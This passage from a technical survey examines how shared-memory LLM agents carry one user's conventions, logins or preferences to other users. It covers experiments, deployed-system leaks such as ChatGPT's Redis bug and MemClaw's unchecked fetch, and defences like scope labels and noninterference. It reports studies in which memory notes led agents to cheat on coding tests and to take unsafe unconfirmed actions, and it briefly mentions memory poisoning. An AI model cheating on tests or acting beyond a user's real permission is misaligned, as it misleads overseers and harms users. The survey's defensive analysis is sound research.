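Most of the anomalies described so far occur only when two runs overlap, but an agent can also carry a mistake from one user to another when it serves them hours apart. Cross-user contamination occurs when the agent reuses something valid only for one user and so gives another user a worse result. The agent has ignored or lost the memory's scope, meaning the users, tasks and conditions for which the memory is valid or may be disclosed.

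Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured how often contamination between users happens when everyone makes ordinary, honest requests. An attacker can use the same path, and Lin and colleagues describe how poisoned content can spread through shared memory stores.

### Running a request with and without another user's record

Yang and colleagues model a shared-memory agent as three functions. The write function W updates the memory after each interaction. The read function R picks out what the agent will see for a new request, and the agent function f turns the request and that material into an answer and any actions. If S is the memory before the first user's interaction and S+ is the memory after it, then:

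```
S+     = W(S, first user, request, answer, actions)
before = f(later user, later request, R(S,  later user, later request))
after  = f(later user, later request, R(S+, later user, later request))
```

The test compares `before` with `after`. A difference counts as contamination if it comes from the first user's record and makes the result worse for the later user's task. The second condition is needed because shared memory is supposed to change later results, usually for the better.

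Yang and colleagues divide contamination into three types, according to what the agent wrongly carries over. The examples come from their tests on hospital records.

| Type | What the agent carries over | What the first user asked for | What the later user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | One user's meaning for an ambiguous term | The five most frequent lab tests, counting microbiology cultures as lab tests | A list that includes cultures, in reply to a plain question about lab tests |
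| Transformation | One user's rule for processing or presenting results | A patient's number of hospital visits, reported only as "zero" or "nonzero" | "Nonzero", when the answer is 1 |
| Procedural | One user's way of doing the work | The most frequent procedures, counting each patient once | A ranking by patients, when the question was about how often staff performed each procedure |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap. For instance, they class counting each patient once as procedural but elsewhere list "unique-only counting" as a transformation.

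The tests used two agents, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code. It stores each past question with some background knowledge and the code that answered it, and uses these entries as worked examples for new questions. It was tested on two public collections of hospital data, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace built with MURMUR, a framework for studying agents that serve groups. It kept each user's conversation in its context when serving the next user, and had no separate store of records.

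Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions by hand (11 for MIMIC-III, 14 for eICU and 9 for Slack), each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They paired each convention with up to three later requests and ran every pair three times. The agent's result was contaminated in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack.

These rates show how often GPT-4o followed another user's convention when a related one was in its context. The researchers chose later requests that were related to the convention and that the agent handled correctly without it. EHRAgent's memory held only four records before the first user's interaction and five after it, and the agent retrieved four for each question. Because the researchers also made the two users' questions similar, they expected the agent to retrieve the new record. A large memory with few related questions could produce far less contamination.

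The Slack figure also measures something slightly different. For hospital questions, the researchers compared the agent's answer with the known correct one, but for Slack a second model judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the convention. Adding an unrequested "Action item" line to a summary therefore counted the same as posting a survey in the wrong channel and halving its audience.

Many of the hospital failures were wrong answers that gave no sign of error. On eICU, 98% of failures were wrong answers and 2% were cases where the agent returned no answer. On MIMIC-III, the split was 59% to 41%. Multiplying these shares by the contamination rates shows that about 69% of the later users' runs on eICU and 35% on MIMIC-III ended in a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that questions about MIMIC-III usually need data from more tables, so altered code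 is more likely to crash, whereas on eICU it tends to run and return the wrong number.

### Newer models and the chance of exposure

The closest tests on models newer than GPT-4o use different tasks, and their results depend heavily on what else the agent can see.

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied agents that find another user's password in shared memory. They split the chance of harm into three factors:

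`P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse, given exposure) × P(account changes, given misuse)`

Because the experiments on hospital records made exposure nearly certain, their rates correspond roughly to the second factor. So and colleagues measured the factors separately in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 99 users. They filled a memory with 763 past logins and let the agent search it. In their main configuration, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required, but DeepSeek Flash used someone else's login in at most 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did in 30 runs.

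The results reversed when the experimenters replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's and presented it as a record from the user's earlier sessions. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, each used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and the other person's account changed in 4 to 15 of those 35 runs. When the models could also see the user's own login, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet. A convention in EHRAgent's memory resembles the case where the models saw only the wrong login, because the later user has usually stated no rule of their own.

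Some of this misuse was also hard to notice. In 29 runs, agents passed AppWorld's test of task success while using another person's account.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines preferences, which are closer to conventions than passwords are. In one configuration, the agent retrieved up to ten stored preferences at a time, including at least seven from the current user where enough were available. The rest were labeled as other users' preferences, and the agent was instructed not to let them override the current user's. Four models released in 2025 and 2026 still misapplied some of the other users' preferences. One booked a business-class flight to Seoul because another user preferred business class, although the task required economy. Another ordered a hot milk tea because a different user had once done so, and told the customer that hot was the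 customer's own earlier preference.

Hu and colleagues counted such a case only if a judge model confirmed it three times. They found it in about 3.4% of the failed tasks where the agent could see other users' preferences, and in 10.7% of Gemma 4's failed coding tasks. These are shares of failures, not of all runs, so they cannot be compared with the rates of 57% to 71%. They still suggest that contamination is much rarer when the agent also has the user's own preferences and information about whose the others are.

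The study closest in design to Yang and colleagues' test involves only one user. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models on tasks with and without notes from earlier, harmless sessions. In one experiment, a user doing minor clean-up work told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. With its own notes from that session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 later took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with less than 1% without the notes. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58% of tasks when it had its notes.

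More capable models were not consistently safer. In another experiment, the agent first repaired outdated software tests, as it should have, and then faced coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Its notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the stronger Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. These sessions involved no other users, so they show an agent applying a memory in the wrong situation rather than to the wrong person. If the notes were in a shared store, the agent could take the same unchecked actions for a colleague who had never waived confirmation.

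### Cleaning memories before they are stored

To keep conventions out of the memory, Yang and colleagues built a sanitizer, a separate GPT-4o call that rewrites each interaction before the agent stores it. The sanitizer keeps the basic task and the facts, and removes personal preferences, special meanings and ways of working. If it can't separate the two, the agent stores nothing. The table shows contamination without and then with the sanitizer.

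| Setting | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

The test was fairly easy for the sanitizer, whose instructions named several of the planted conventions, such as rounding, cutting dates to the month and reporting only "zero" or "nonzero". The sanitizer almost eliminated contamination in Slack, where the memory held only conversation. With the hospital records, it removed the sentence that stated the convention but often left the code that implemented it.

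In one case, a user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed between two readings and said they wanted only the size of the change. EHRAgent wrote code that subtracted the lowest of all the readings from the highest. The sanitizer deleted the user's instruction about size but kept the code. When a later user asked the same kind of question without that instruction, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1. The code was doubtful even for the first user, since the range of all the readings need not equal the change from the first to the last, so the agent passed on a programming error as well as the first user's convention.

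How much contamination survives sanitizing depends on where the convention sits in the code. Rounding is one function call, which another program could find and delete. Counting patients instead of events can affect the whole query, including the order of its joins and its intermediate totals. This may be why the sanitizer was least effective against procedural conventions on both hospital datasets. The contamination that survives also depends on how closely the agent copies its examples. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of the questions need at least three joins. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent therefore relies more on stored code there, which would explain why transformation contamination fell only to 47%, compared with 7% on eICU.

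On eICU, the loss of a good example probably explains few of the transformation failures in the original comparison. Whenever the agent retrieves the added fifth record, one of the four original examples drops out of view, which could itself cause mistakes. A sanitized record also displaces an example, unless the sanitizer stores nothing, yet transformation failures on eICU still fell to 7% with sanitization. This explanation is harder to rule out for MIMIC-III, where the failure rates after sanitization are higher.

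In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they gave agents summaries of hostile conversations. The summaries passed a standard toxicity check but still made the agents' later messages more hostile. Cleaning the conversation before the agent summarised it greatly reduced this effect, while cleaning the finished summary could leave it in place. The corresponding step for EHRAgent would be to remove the convention before writing any code for storage. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the agent writes new code each time from a cleaned description of the task.

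### Three users, one after another

Yang and colleagues illustrate contamination with a question about the previous year. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla use the hospital's agent, and each run finishes before the next starts. Ana asks how many patients there were last year. The agent counts the previous calendar year and correctly answers 0. Ben asks the same question but adds that he means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and stores his definition. Carla then asks the question in Ana's words, also meaning the calendar year, but the agent applies Ben's definition and wrongly answers 2.

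Let m be the remembered meaning of "last year" and d the patient records. The runs are T1, T2 and T3:

`r1(m=none)  r1(d)  c1`
`r2(m=none)  r2(d)  w2(m=past 12 months)  c2`
`r3(m=past 12 months)  r3(d)  c3`

No run writes to d, so d adds no arrows to the precedence graph. Ana's run read m before Ben's run wrote it, which gives a read-write arrow from T1 to T2. Carla's run read what Ben's run had written, which gives a write-read arrow from T2 to T3. Ana's and Carla's runs only read m, so no arrow connects them.

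```
T1 (Ana)  --read-write on m-->  T2 (Ben)  --write-read on m-->  T3 (Carla)
```

The graph has no cycle, so the history is serializable. It is already serial, because the three runs never overlapped. It also meets strict serializability, which requires the equivalent serial order to preserve the actual order of non-overlapping transactions. Carla's answer is still wrong despite these guarantees. Recording Ana's question in memory as well would only add more arrows pointing forward from T1, so the graph would still have no cycle.

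Carla could have gotten the right answer if the users had gone in a different order. Suppose the agent always follows a stored definition when it finds one. Then everyone who comes after Ben gets 2. Of the six possible orders, Ana and Carla both get the right answer only in the two where Ben comes last. One of them gets a wrong answer in the two where he comes second, and both do in the two where he comes first. A serializable database may produce any of the six, because every serial order is acceptable under serializability.

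That assumption comes from the definition of a transaction, which Berenson and colleagues describe as a group of actions that takes the database from one consistent state to another. If each transaction does this when run alone, any number of them run one at a time will too. A programmer can check in advance that a bank transfer does this. Ben's run also looks correct on its own, since he got the answer he wanted, but it left behind a definition that was wrong for the next person.

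### Whether a stronger level would help

No isolation level in the usual ranking is stronger than serializability, so choosing a stronger one is not an option. Berenson and colleagues call one level stronger than another if it rules out more of the non-serializable histories, and they ignore differences in which serializable histories the levels allow. They also point out that none of the SQL standard's three phenomena can occur in a serial history. Khan's stricter rule for agents, that whatever a run has read must still be current when it writes, does not help either, because Ben's definition was still current when Carla's run finished and her run wrote nothing to memory.

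Someone could define a new level that rejects this history, but it would also reject useful sharing. Suppose Carla also means the past 12 months and just hasn't said so. The agent reads the same records in the same order and gives the same answer, which is now right. Ben has saved her from a misunderstanding, which is what a shared memory is for. The two histories are identical down to the values read and written, so any rule based only on the history must accept both or reject both. Banning every arrow from one user's writes to another user's reads would protect Carla, but that amounts to noninterference and would end the sharing.

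A better reply is to put the missing information into the database. Each memory could have a field for its scope, and a consistency rule could govern how agents use it. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, state such a rule for MIXUA, a memory system that serves many users through several agents:

`audience ⊆ (where the memory is valid) ∩ (where it may be disclosed)`

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends a matching rule for writes, under which a shared write may keep or narrow a memory's scope but must never silently widen it. If Ben's definition had carried the scope "Ben only", the database could have withheld it from Carla's run, and Carla would have got the right answer. This scope constraint would work just as well at the weakest isolation level, because the protection comes from the label and not from the order of the transactions.

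Someone or something also has to label each memory correctly. Liang and colleagues write sc(H) for the set of situations that the original conversation H really covers, and sc(m) for the set that the stored memory m is labeled as covering. They use a third set for the situations in which the agent applies m. A database can compare a new request with sc(m), but it has no access to sc(H), which depends on what the user meant.

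Agents often get sc(m) wrong. In the experiment on confirmation, a model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two steps on a five-step scale. One note turned a remark from a single clean-up job into a standing rule to go ahead with actions such as deletions. Even a correct scope may not prevent unsafe actions once the agent can see the memory. When the agents received the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, the instruction kept its original scope, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of the later tasks.

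Withholding a memory from the wrong users avoids that second problem when the memory suits only some users, but not when it suits only some of one user's tasks. For example, Ben may want the past 12 months for a staffing review and the calendar year for an annual report, but a memory labeled only with his name would apply to both.

MIXUA shows that a model can assign scopes fairly well in favourable conditions. The system sorts each lesson by whether it should reach one user or all users, and one agent or all agents. Across its four main versions, 0.9% to 4.8% of checks found one user's preference in another user's memory, and agents followed 80% to 90% of the preferences their own users had stated earlier. Sharing also raised task success by 13 to 16 percentage points compared with no memory. The preferences were simple ones about documents, such as a date format or a banned punctuation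 mark, and users stated them openly. MIXUA also has no scope between one user and everyone. If Ben's whole department counts by the past 12 months, the system has to either keep that definition from his colleagues or give it to the entire hospital.

A system can record who owns a memory more easily than it can record where that memory applies. In experiments by So and colleagues, naming the owner in the sentence that contained the login cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one. When they deliberately labelled someone else's login with the current user's name, DeepSeek misused it in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. They recommend taking the owner's name from the authenticated session, which works because the system knows who was logged in when the agent stored the record. The system can use the session to identify Ben as the source of the definition, but not to determine whether the definition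 applies to Carla's question. That depends on what Carla means by "last year", and she may not realise that the phrase has two readings.

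## Reported incidents in deployed systems

When an agent gives a wrong answer because it used another user's data, the answer looks like any other, so the user has no reason to report it. The incidents that become public are mostly those in which someone sees information that clearly belongs to someone else, such as a stranger's name or bank balance. OpenAI and the builders of the memory service MemClaw have each explained how data could reach the wrong user. Both faults were in ordinary server code and did not involve the language model.

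### ChatGPT and the leftover reply

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of another user's conversations in their chat history. OpenAI took the service offline. *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, which OpenAI published the same week, explains the fault.

To avoid querying its database for every request, OpenAI kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast store that often serves as a cache. The server reached Redis through a pool of connections that all users' requests shared. Each connection behaved like two queues, one for requests and one for replies. Normally the server put a request in the first queue, took the reply from the second, and returned the connection to the pool. A cancelled request broke this routine. With Ana and Ben as two ChatGPT users, it went as follows:

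1. The server takes a connection from the pool and sends a request for Ana's data.
2. Something cancels the request after the server has sent it but before the server has collected the reply.
3. The connection goes back to the pool with Ana's reply still to be collected.
4. The server picks the same connection for Ben and sends a request for his data.
5. It takes the first reply in the queue, which is Ana's, and treats it as Ben's.

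This usually caused a server error, and Ben had to try again. But if Ana's data happened to match the type that Ben's request expected, the reply looked valid and the server used it. The bug was in redis-py, the open-source library through which OpenAI's server talked to Redis. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge of cancelled requests, which gave each connection a small chance of returning the wrong data.

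Besides chat titles, some users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. OpenAI also found that the bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. To see them, another subscriber would have had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription management page during those hours. OpenAI therefore believed that the number of people whose data someone else saw was extremely low, but it gave no count.

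In theory, every isolation level forbids what happened to Ben. His request read his own record but got a value that nobody had ever written to it, which no serial order of the transactions can produce. A stricter database setting would not have helped, because the stored values were correct and the mix-up happened on the way back to the server. It could happen even if Ben's request began after Ana's had ended, as long as both used the same connection.

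OpenAI tested and deployed a fix for the library. It also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. This check is more general than the fix because it would catch a misdirected record whatever the cause.

### Muse and the bank balances

Muse is a consumer agent that Meta launched in September 2026 to run errands such as answering email, booking appointments and shopping. People had downloaded it more than 10 million times by November. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026, Reuters) reviews more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done unasked. Muse had sent some of them unrequested career advice, or messages about childcare requests and orders that they had never made. One employee was using Muse to chat about the weather and tides for fishing when it added, unprompted, that his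 Capital One balance was $2722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance $5899.57. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with Muse and was "afraid it's sending other's bank info to me". In another post, also described in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026), an employee reported that Muse had offered to message a seller about a coffee table in what the employee called "not my conversation".

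Meta has not confirmed that any of these messages contained another person's data. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the examples were isolated incidents, that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations, and that Meta had already dealt with them. According to Constantin, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team had told colleagues in early November that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response, often about uncomfortable topics such as money and security. Reuters could not establish whether the data in the messages was real or made up.

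Meta also told TechCrunch that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one, and that they often see features and behaviour not available elsewhere (Сизов, 2026, *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*, in Ukrainian). This is a good reason not to use the posts to estimate how often the public has the same trouble. It doesn't settle where the bank balances came from, because a test version could either leak real data or make data up.

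Meta has also assured users that each agent runs in its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. This should stop one agent from reading files on another's machine. It would not protect against a fault in any service the agents share outside those machines, though the Reuters report contains no evidence of such a fault.

One of the posts has an explanation that outsiders could check. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she did not think she had connected. Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to reproduce the access. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used the accessibility and screenshot tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone. So Muse probably got the sister's message from the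 employee's own phone. That may well be a privacy violation, but it did not require data to pass between users.

The bank balances remain unexplained. If Muse invented them, it read no other user's data, so there was no interference for an isolation level to prevent. If Muse sent one user's message to another, the fault would resemble the one at OpenAI, and a stricter isolation level would not have stopped it.

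### Why a screenshot cannot settle the matter

Users have reported apparent mix-ups in other products, including Anthropic's chat service Claude.ai in May 2026 and an AI product called Instinct in September 2026. Both reports are unconfirmed. A screenshot can show that a message appeared on someone's screen, but not where the model got the message's content.

An analogy with evidence in general may help. How far a screenshot should move an observer towards believing in a leak depends on a ratio:

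`odds of a leak afterwards = odds before × P(message | leak) / P(message | invention)`

A language model can invent a bank balance down to the cent as easily as it can repeat a real one. Similarly, a message about an order the user never placed could describe a stranger's order or one that never existed. When a leak and an invention are about equally likely to produce the same message, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the screenshot barely changes the odds of a leak. If Meta's employee was right that Muse's inventions favour finance and security, the ratio for a bank balance is lower still, because invention then tends to produce alarming messages. With millions of users, even a very rare kind of invention will give somebody a convincing screenshot.

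Models also make up whole documents. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, notes that file uploads can fail without warning and that models tend to answer anyway. When OpenAI tested its o3 model with questions about images that the testers had removed, the model still gave an answer in 86.7% of cases. Suppose a user uploads a contract, the upload fails, and the assistant summarises a different contract between two named companies. To the user, this looks exactly like receiving a stranger's file. (o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may well differ.)

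An operator can't rule out a leak just by calling the output a hallucination, because the two can look the same. But if the supposed owner of a bank account confirms the balance, the match is unlikely to be chance. The operator's logs, which outsiders can't normally search, are usually better evidence because they can show which records the system fetched for which account. OpenAI searched its logs to check that messages were available only to the right user, and combined several sources of data to identify the people affected.

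A tester can also store a secret containing a random string, known as a canary token, and then look for that string in what other users or agents receive. A model has practically no chance of inventing the same string, so finding it shows that the stored record leaked.

### A fetch that ignored the caller's group

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a test with such tokens on MemClaw, a live memory service built by the group that tested it. On 30 May 2026, the group set up four teams of six agents inside one customer's account. One agent in each team stored two secrets, one for its team and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then tried to retrieve each of the eight secrets, for a total of 192 attempts. The scopes permitted 28 of these and forbade the other 164.

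Agents using MemClaw can search for a memory by meaning or fetch it directly by its identifier. Fetching by identifier returned the secret in all 164 forbidden cases. However, these attempts used a key that covers the customer's whole account by design, so the result is weaker evidence of an isolation failure than it seems.

The group therefore repeated the fetch with keys that were each tied to a single agent. MemClaw gives each agent a trust level. An agent at level 1 may write in its own team but needs at least level 2 to read other teams' memories. An agent at level 1 nonetheless fetched a record from another team.

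The service's gateway, which receives each request, had looked up the agent's identity and attached it to the request. But the handler, the code that fetches the memory, compared only the customer account on the memory with the one on the request. It did not check the agent, its team, its trust level or the memory's scope. The paper calls this a confused deputy, a long-known security fault in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of a caller with narrower ones.

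While the gap was open, anyone with an agent's key could read any memory in the account if they had its identifier. Identifiers are not always secret. In the paper's provenance tests, for example, each derived memory carried the identifier of its source, so a widely shared summary could reveal the identifier of a restricted memory.

The group reported the gap, and on 31 May the service began applying its scope filter for searches to fetches as well. In a new test, agents at level 1 obtained none of 36 records from other teams. Agents at level 2, which are allowed to read them, obtained all 36, and fetches within a team still worked in 12 of 12 attempts. The handler now answers a forbidden request as if the memory did not exist, so the response does not reveal that it does.

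The search filter also had faults. Searches for one team's memories still returned another team's secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden cases (44%) and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 permitted ones. Yet in a separate test with 40 facts, readers outside the team found none of them in 80 searches. The retest after the repair covered fetches by identifier but not searches, so it doesn't show whether the 44% leak rate has fallen.

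There is also less evidence for the original gap than for its repair. The evidence for the gap consists of a handful of fetches and a reading of the code, and nobody can reproduce the gap now that the service has changed. The group did publish the records of the later test. All the tests took place inside one customer's account, so the results apply to colleagues or departments that share a service, not to separate companies.

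Serializability would have allowed both the forbidden fetch and the disclosure of the salary note. Locks or snapshots would only have ensured that the second agent received a consistent copy of data it should not have had.

### Asana's connector

At Asana, which sells project management software, the boundary between companies failed. On 1 May 2025 Asana released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications query outside sources. Customers could then ask an assistant about their projects in ordinary language. On 4 June, Asana discovered a bug in the server that, it told customers, "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the server (quoted by the security firm UpGuard, 2025). The information could include projects, teams and tasks, but only within the permissions of the person using the server.

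Asana attributed the exposure to its own code and said there had been no attack. There is no sign that anyone looked at another organisation's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the number of affected customers at roughly 1,000, out of more than 130,000 paying customers. Asana had given the 1,000 figure to the news site BleepingComputer. According to UpGuard's timeline, Asana notified every customer with a user of the connector, so the figure may be the number of organisations that could have been exposed rather than the number that were.

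Customers learned of the problem fairly late. The status messages collected in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) describe the shutdown from 5 June as maintenance. They first mention a bug on 16 June, the day Asana began notifying customers. The connector returned on 17 June, and each customer had to reconnect it manually.

Lyons reported in The Register that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. The connector may have lacked a check on which organisation a task belonged to, or it may have mixed up two users' sessions, much as OpenAI's server mixed up two replies. UpGuard's advice to separate customers strictly and grant the narrowest possible permissions is sensible, but it does not identify the cause. An isolation level would not fix a missing check, because it does not determine which organisation may read a task.

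Fixing the flaw did not necessarily remove data that had already leaked. Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed and delete anyone else's data, and TechRadar advised them to check AI-generated summaries as well. An assistant that read another customer's task in May could have copied its contents into a summary still in use in July. If the assistant also had a memory shared across users, the copy could reach more people without passing through Asana again.

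Muse had a simpler access problem in October 2026, this time with chats that users had chosen to share. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) reports that each shared chat's web address contained a descriptive title and a random identifier. Both could appear in searchable records of the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Researchers found them there, and Meta suspended the feature. A random address protects a document only while the address stays secret, and the same was true of MemClaw's identifiers before the repair.

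### Sorting the incidents by layer

None of these incidents is known to be a classical database anomaly like the lost to-do list in deer-flow, and none is a confirmed case of an agent misapplying a memory it was allowed to read. The evidence for misapplied memories comes from experiments such as those by Yang and colleagues. The lack of confirmed incidents does not show that the fault is rare in practice. An operator can search its logs for a record that went to the wrong account, but that search would miss an agent applying Ben's definition to Carla's question, because every record went where it was supposed to go.

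| Layer | Case | What the operator confirmed | Would a stricter isolation level have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbing: a reply reaches the wrong request | ChatGPT, March 2023 | The cause, the data exposed and the share of subscribers at risk | No. The stored data was correct, and the mix-up happened in the connection |
| Access check: the reader has no right to the record | MemClaw, May 2026 | The gap, its cause in the handler and the repair | No. The agent read a committed, current record |
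| Access check: a findable address opens a shared chat | Muse sharing, October 2026 | Meta suspended the feature | No. Timing played no part |
| Access boundary between companies, exact fault unpublished | Asana, May to June 2025 | A bug in the connector and roughly 1,000 affected customers | No, if a check was missing. Otherwise unknown |
| Model's reuse of memory: a permitted record, wrongly applied | Laboratory tests only | No incident | No. It happens in serial histories too |
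| Not established | Muse messages, 2026 | Meta calls many of them hallucinations | Unknown, and irrelevant if Muse invented them |
| Not established | User reports about Claude.ai and Instinct, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unknown |

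## Limiting whose memories can reach whom

Preventing faults like the one in MemClaw requires a guarantee about how information flows between users. The strictest such guarantee is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It later became a formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy.

### Deleting one user's actions

Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* cover Goguen and Meseguer's definition. Under this definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

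Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states this as a test on sequences of actions. The system starts in a state s0. Each action, such as a request to the agent, changes the state and returns an output. A policy lists which users may influence which others. For a sequence of actions α and a user v, purge(α, v) is what remains of α after deleting every action by someone who may not influence v. The system is secure if the following holds for every sequence α and every next action a:

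```
output(run(s0, α), a) = output(run(s0, purge(α, user(a))), a)
```

Here run(s0, α) is the state after the actions in α, and user(a) is the person who requests a. Both sides show the same person making the same request, after the full history on the left and after a history without the forbidden influences on the right.

Suppose the policy forbids Ben to influence Carla in the hospital example, where the agent answered Carla using Ben's meaning of "last year". Let α be Ana's question followed by Ben's, and let a be Carla's question. The agent answers Carla with 2 after the full history, but with 0 if Ben's question is removed. One such difference is enough to show that the system breaks the policy. It would break the policy even if Carla had meant the past 12 months and 2 had been the right answer.

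The with-and-without test by Yang and colleagues is an empirical check of the same kind. It is narrower because it counts only changes that make the result worse and tries a sample of requests instead of every possible sequence. The test can therefore reveal interference but cannot rule it out. Rushby's machine always returns the same output from the same state, whereas a language model may answer the same request differently each time, so a test on an agent has to compare how often each answer occurs.

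One can't try every sequence, but one can sometimes prove noninterference from single steps. Rushby's version of the "unwinding theorem" requires three things for each user v:

1. If two states look the same to v, they give v the same outputs.
2. If two states look the same to v, they still look the same to v after the same action.
3. An action by someone who may not influence v leaves v's view unchanged.

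An agent with a separate store for each user and a model that never changes would meet these conditions if the server around it also met them. OpenAI's pooled connections would have failed the third condition, because one user's cancelled request could change another user's reply. A pooled memory fails that condition as soon as a forbidden user writes something that v's agent can retrieve.

Noninterference also covers influence that leaves no visible trace in the wording. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an observer could tell from a model's replies that a particular memory was among the 15 it had been given from a user's profile. In one case, the observer did better than chance even though the reply never discussed the memory. The memories all came from one user, but the result suggests that searching an agent's answers for another user's words would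 miss some of the influence.

### Why sharing needs controlled release

Full noninterference between all users would end shared memory, because it forbids even helpful changes. For example, deleting the experienced colleague's actions would remove the warning about version numbers that GitHub's newcomer gets, so full noninterference would forbid that warning.

If a policy instead allows the colleague to influence the newcomer, the purge keeps all of the colleague's actions, and the policy puts no limit on what passes between them. Controlled release allows information to pass only through a named channel. One of Rushby's examples is a "downgrader", a trusted component through which material can move from Top Secret to Confidential when no direct route exists. In a shared memory, the downgrader could be a review step between Ben's private notes and the team's store.

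The ordinary purge cannot express such a policy. If Ben may not influence Carla directly, the purge deletes his actions even when a reviewer has approved and published the result, so the published note would count as a violation. Rushby therefore uses Haigh and Young's definition, which also takes into account what happened after each action. Under this definition, Ben's action may affect Carla only if the reviewer acts in between.

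The policy guarantees that notes go through a reviewer, but not that the reviewer checks them well. A reviewer who approved every note would still satisfy it. Rushby treats the required behavior of the components along the route as a separate problem.

If a release rule depends only on the type of content, a program can enforce it without judging what any text means. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a design in which colleagues share a workspace of settings, generated code and version records, but never conversations, reasoning or logs of tool calls. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can query it or load it with their own data. However, leaving out the conversation does not make the rest safe to reuse, because stored code can still carry one user's convention to another, as it did in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

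### Separate stores and ownership filters

The simplest mechanism is a separate store for each user. So and colleagues compared 54 configurations of their shared store of logins, varying how the notes were written, how the agent searched and how many notes it retrieved. Another user's login turned up for 28.9% to 99.6% of the apps a task required. Only partitioning the store by user eliminated this exposure, but users then no longer share memories. Systems designed for both isolation and sharing usually keep private stores alongside a common one.

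An ownership filter lets people keep their records in one store. The service takes the user's identity from the login session, compares it with a list attached to each record, and gives the model only the records that the user may read. Lin and colleagues state the requirement formally. For every query q, user u and memory M, the retrieval function R must satisfy:

```
R(q, u, M) ⊆ { m in M : u ∈ scope(m) }
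```

Here scope(m) is the set of people who may currently retrieve m, so removing someone from it should take effect at the next retrieval.

Lin and colleagues also describe MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks to pooled retrieval, where a search for one user returned another user's entries. Mudgal and colleagues tested three defences, each of which could block the leak by itself: partitioning the store, filtering the search by ownership, and checking the ownership of what the search returned.

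Filtering out other users' records before the search ranks them keeps those records from crowding out the user's own. Suppose the agent instead retrieves the five best matches from everyone's records and then discards those that belong to other people. In the store of logins that So and colleagues built, the retrieved notes all belonged to other users for 79.5% of the required apps, so this late check would have left nothing to use. It would also fall short of noninterference, because Ben could add enough similar notes to push Carla's out of the top five, and discarding his notes afterwards wouldn't bring hers back.

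A filter protects memories only on the routes where it runs, as the unchecked fetch in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* showed. Consolidation, which merges records into summaries, creates another route. Lin and colleagues' rule covers individual records, and they require a separate check on summaries, based on every record that went into them. Without that check, a model could merge Ben's private note into a team summary, and the filter would release the summary because it is labeled "team".

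### Permissions that change over time

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, worked out a design for organisations in which people may use different agents and the agents may open different data. It has a private tier, where each fragment of memory is visible only to the user it came from, and a shared tier. A request from Carla goes through these steps:

1. A coordinating model reads her question and the descriptions of the agents she may use, and sends part of the question to one of them.
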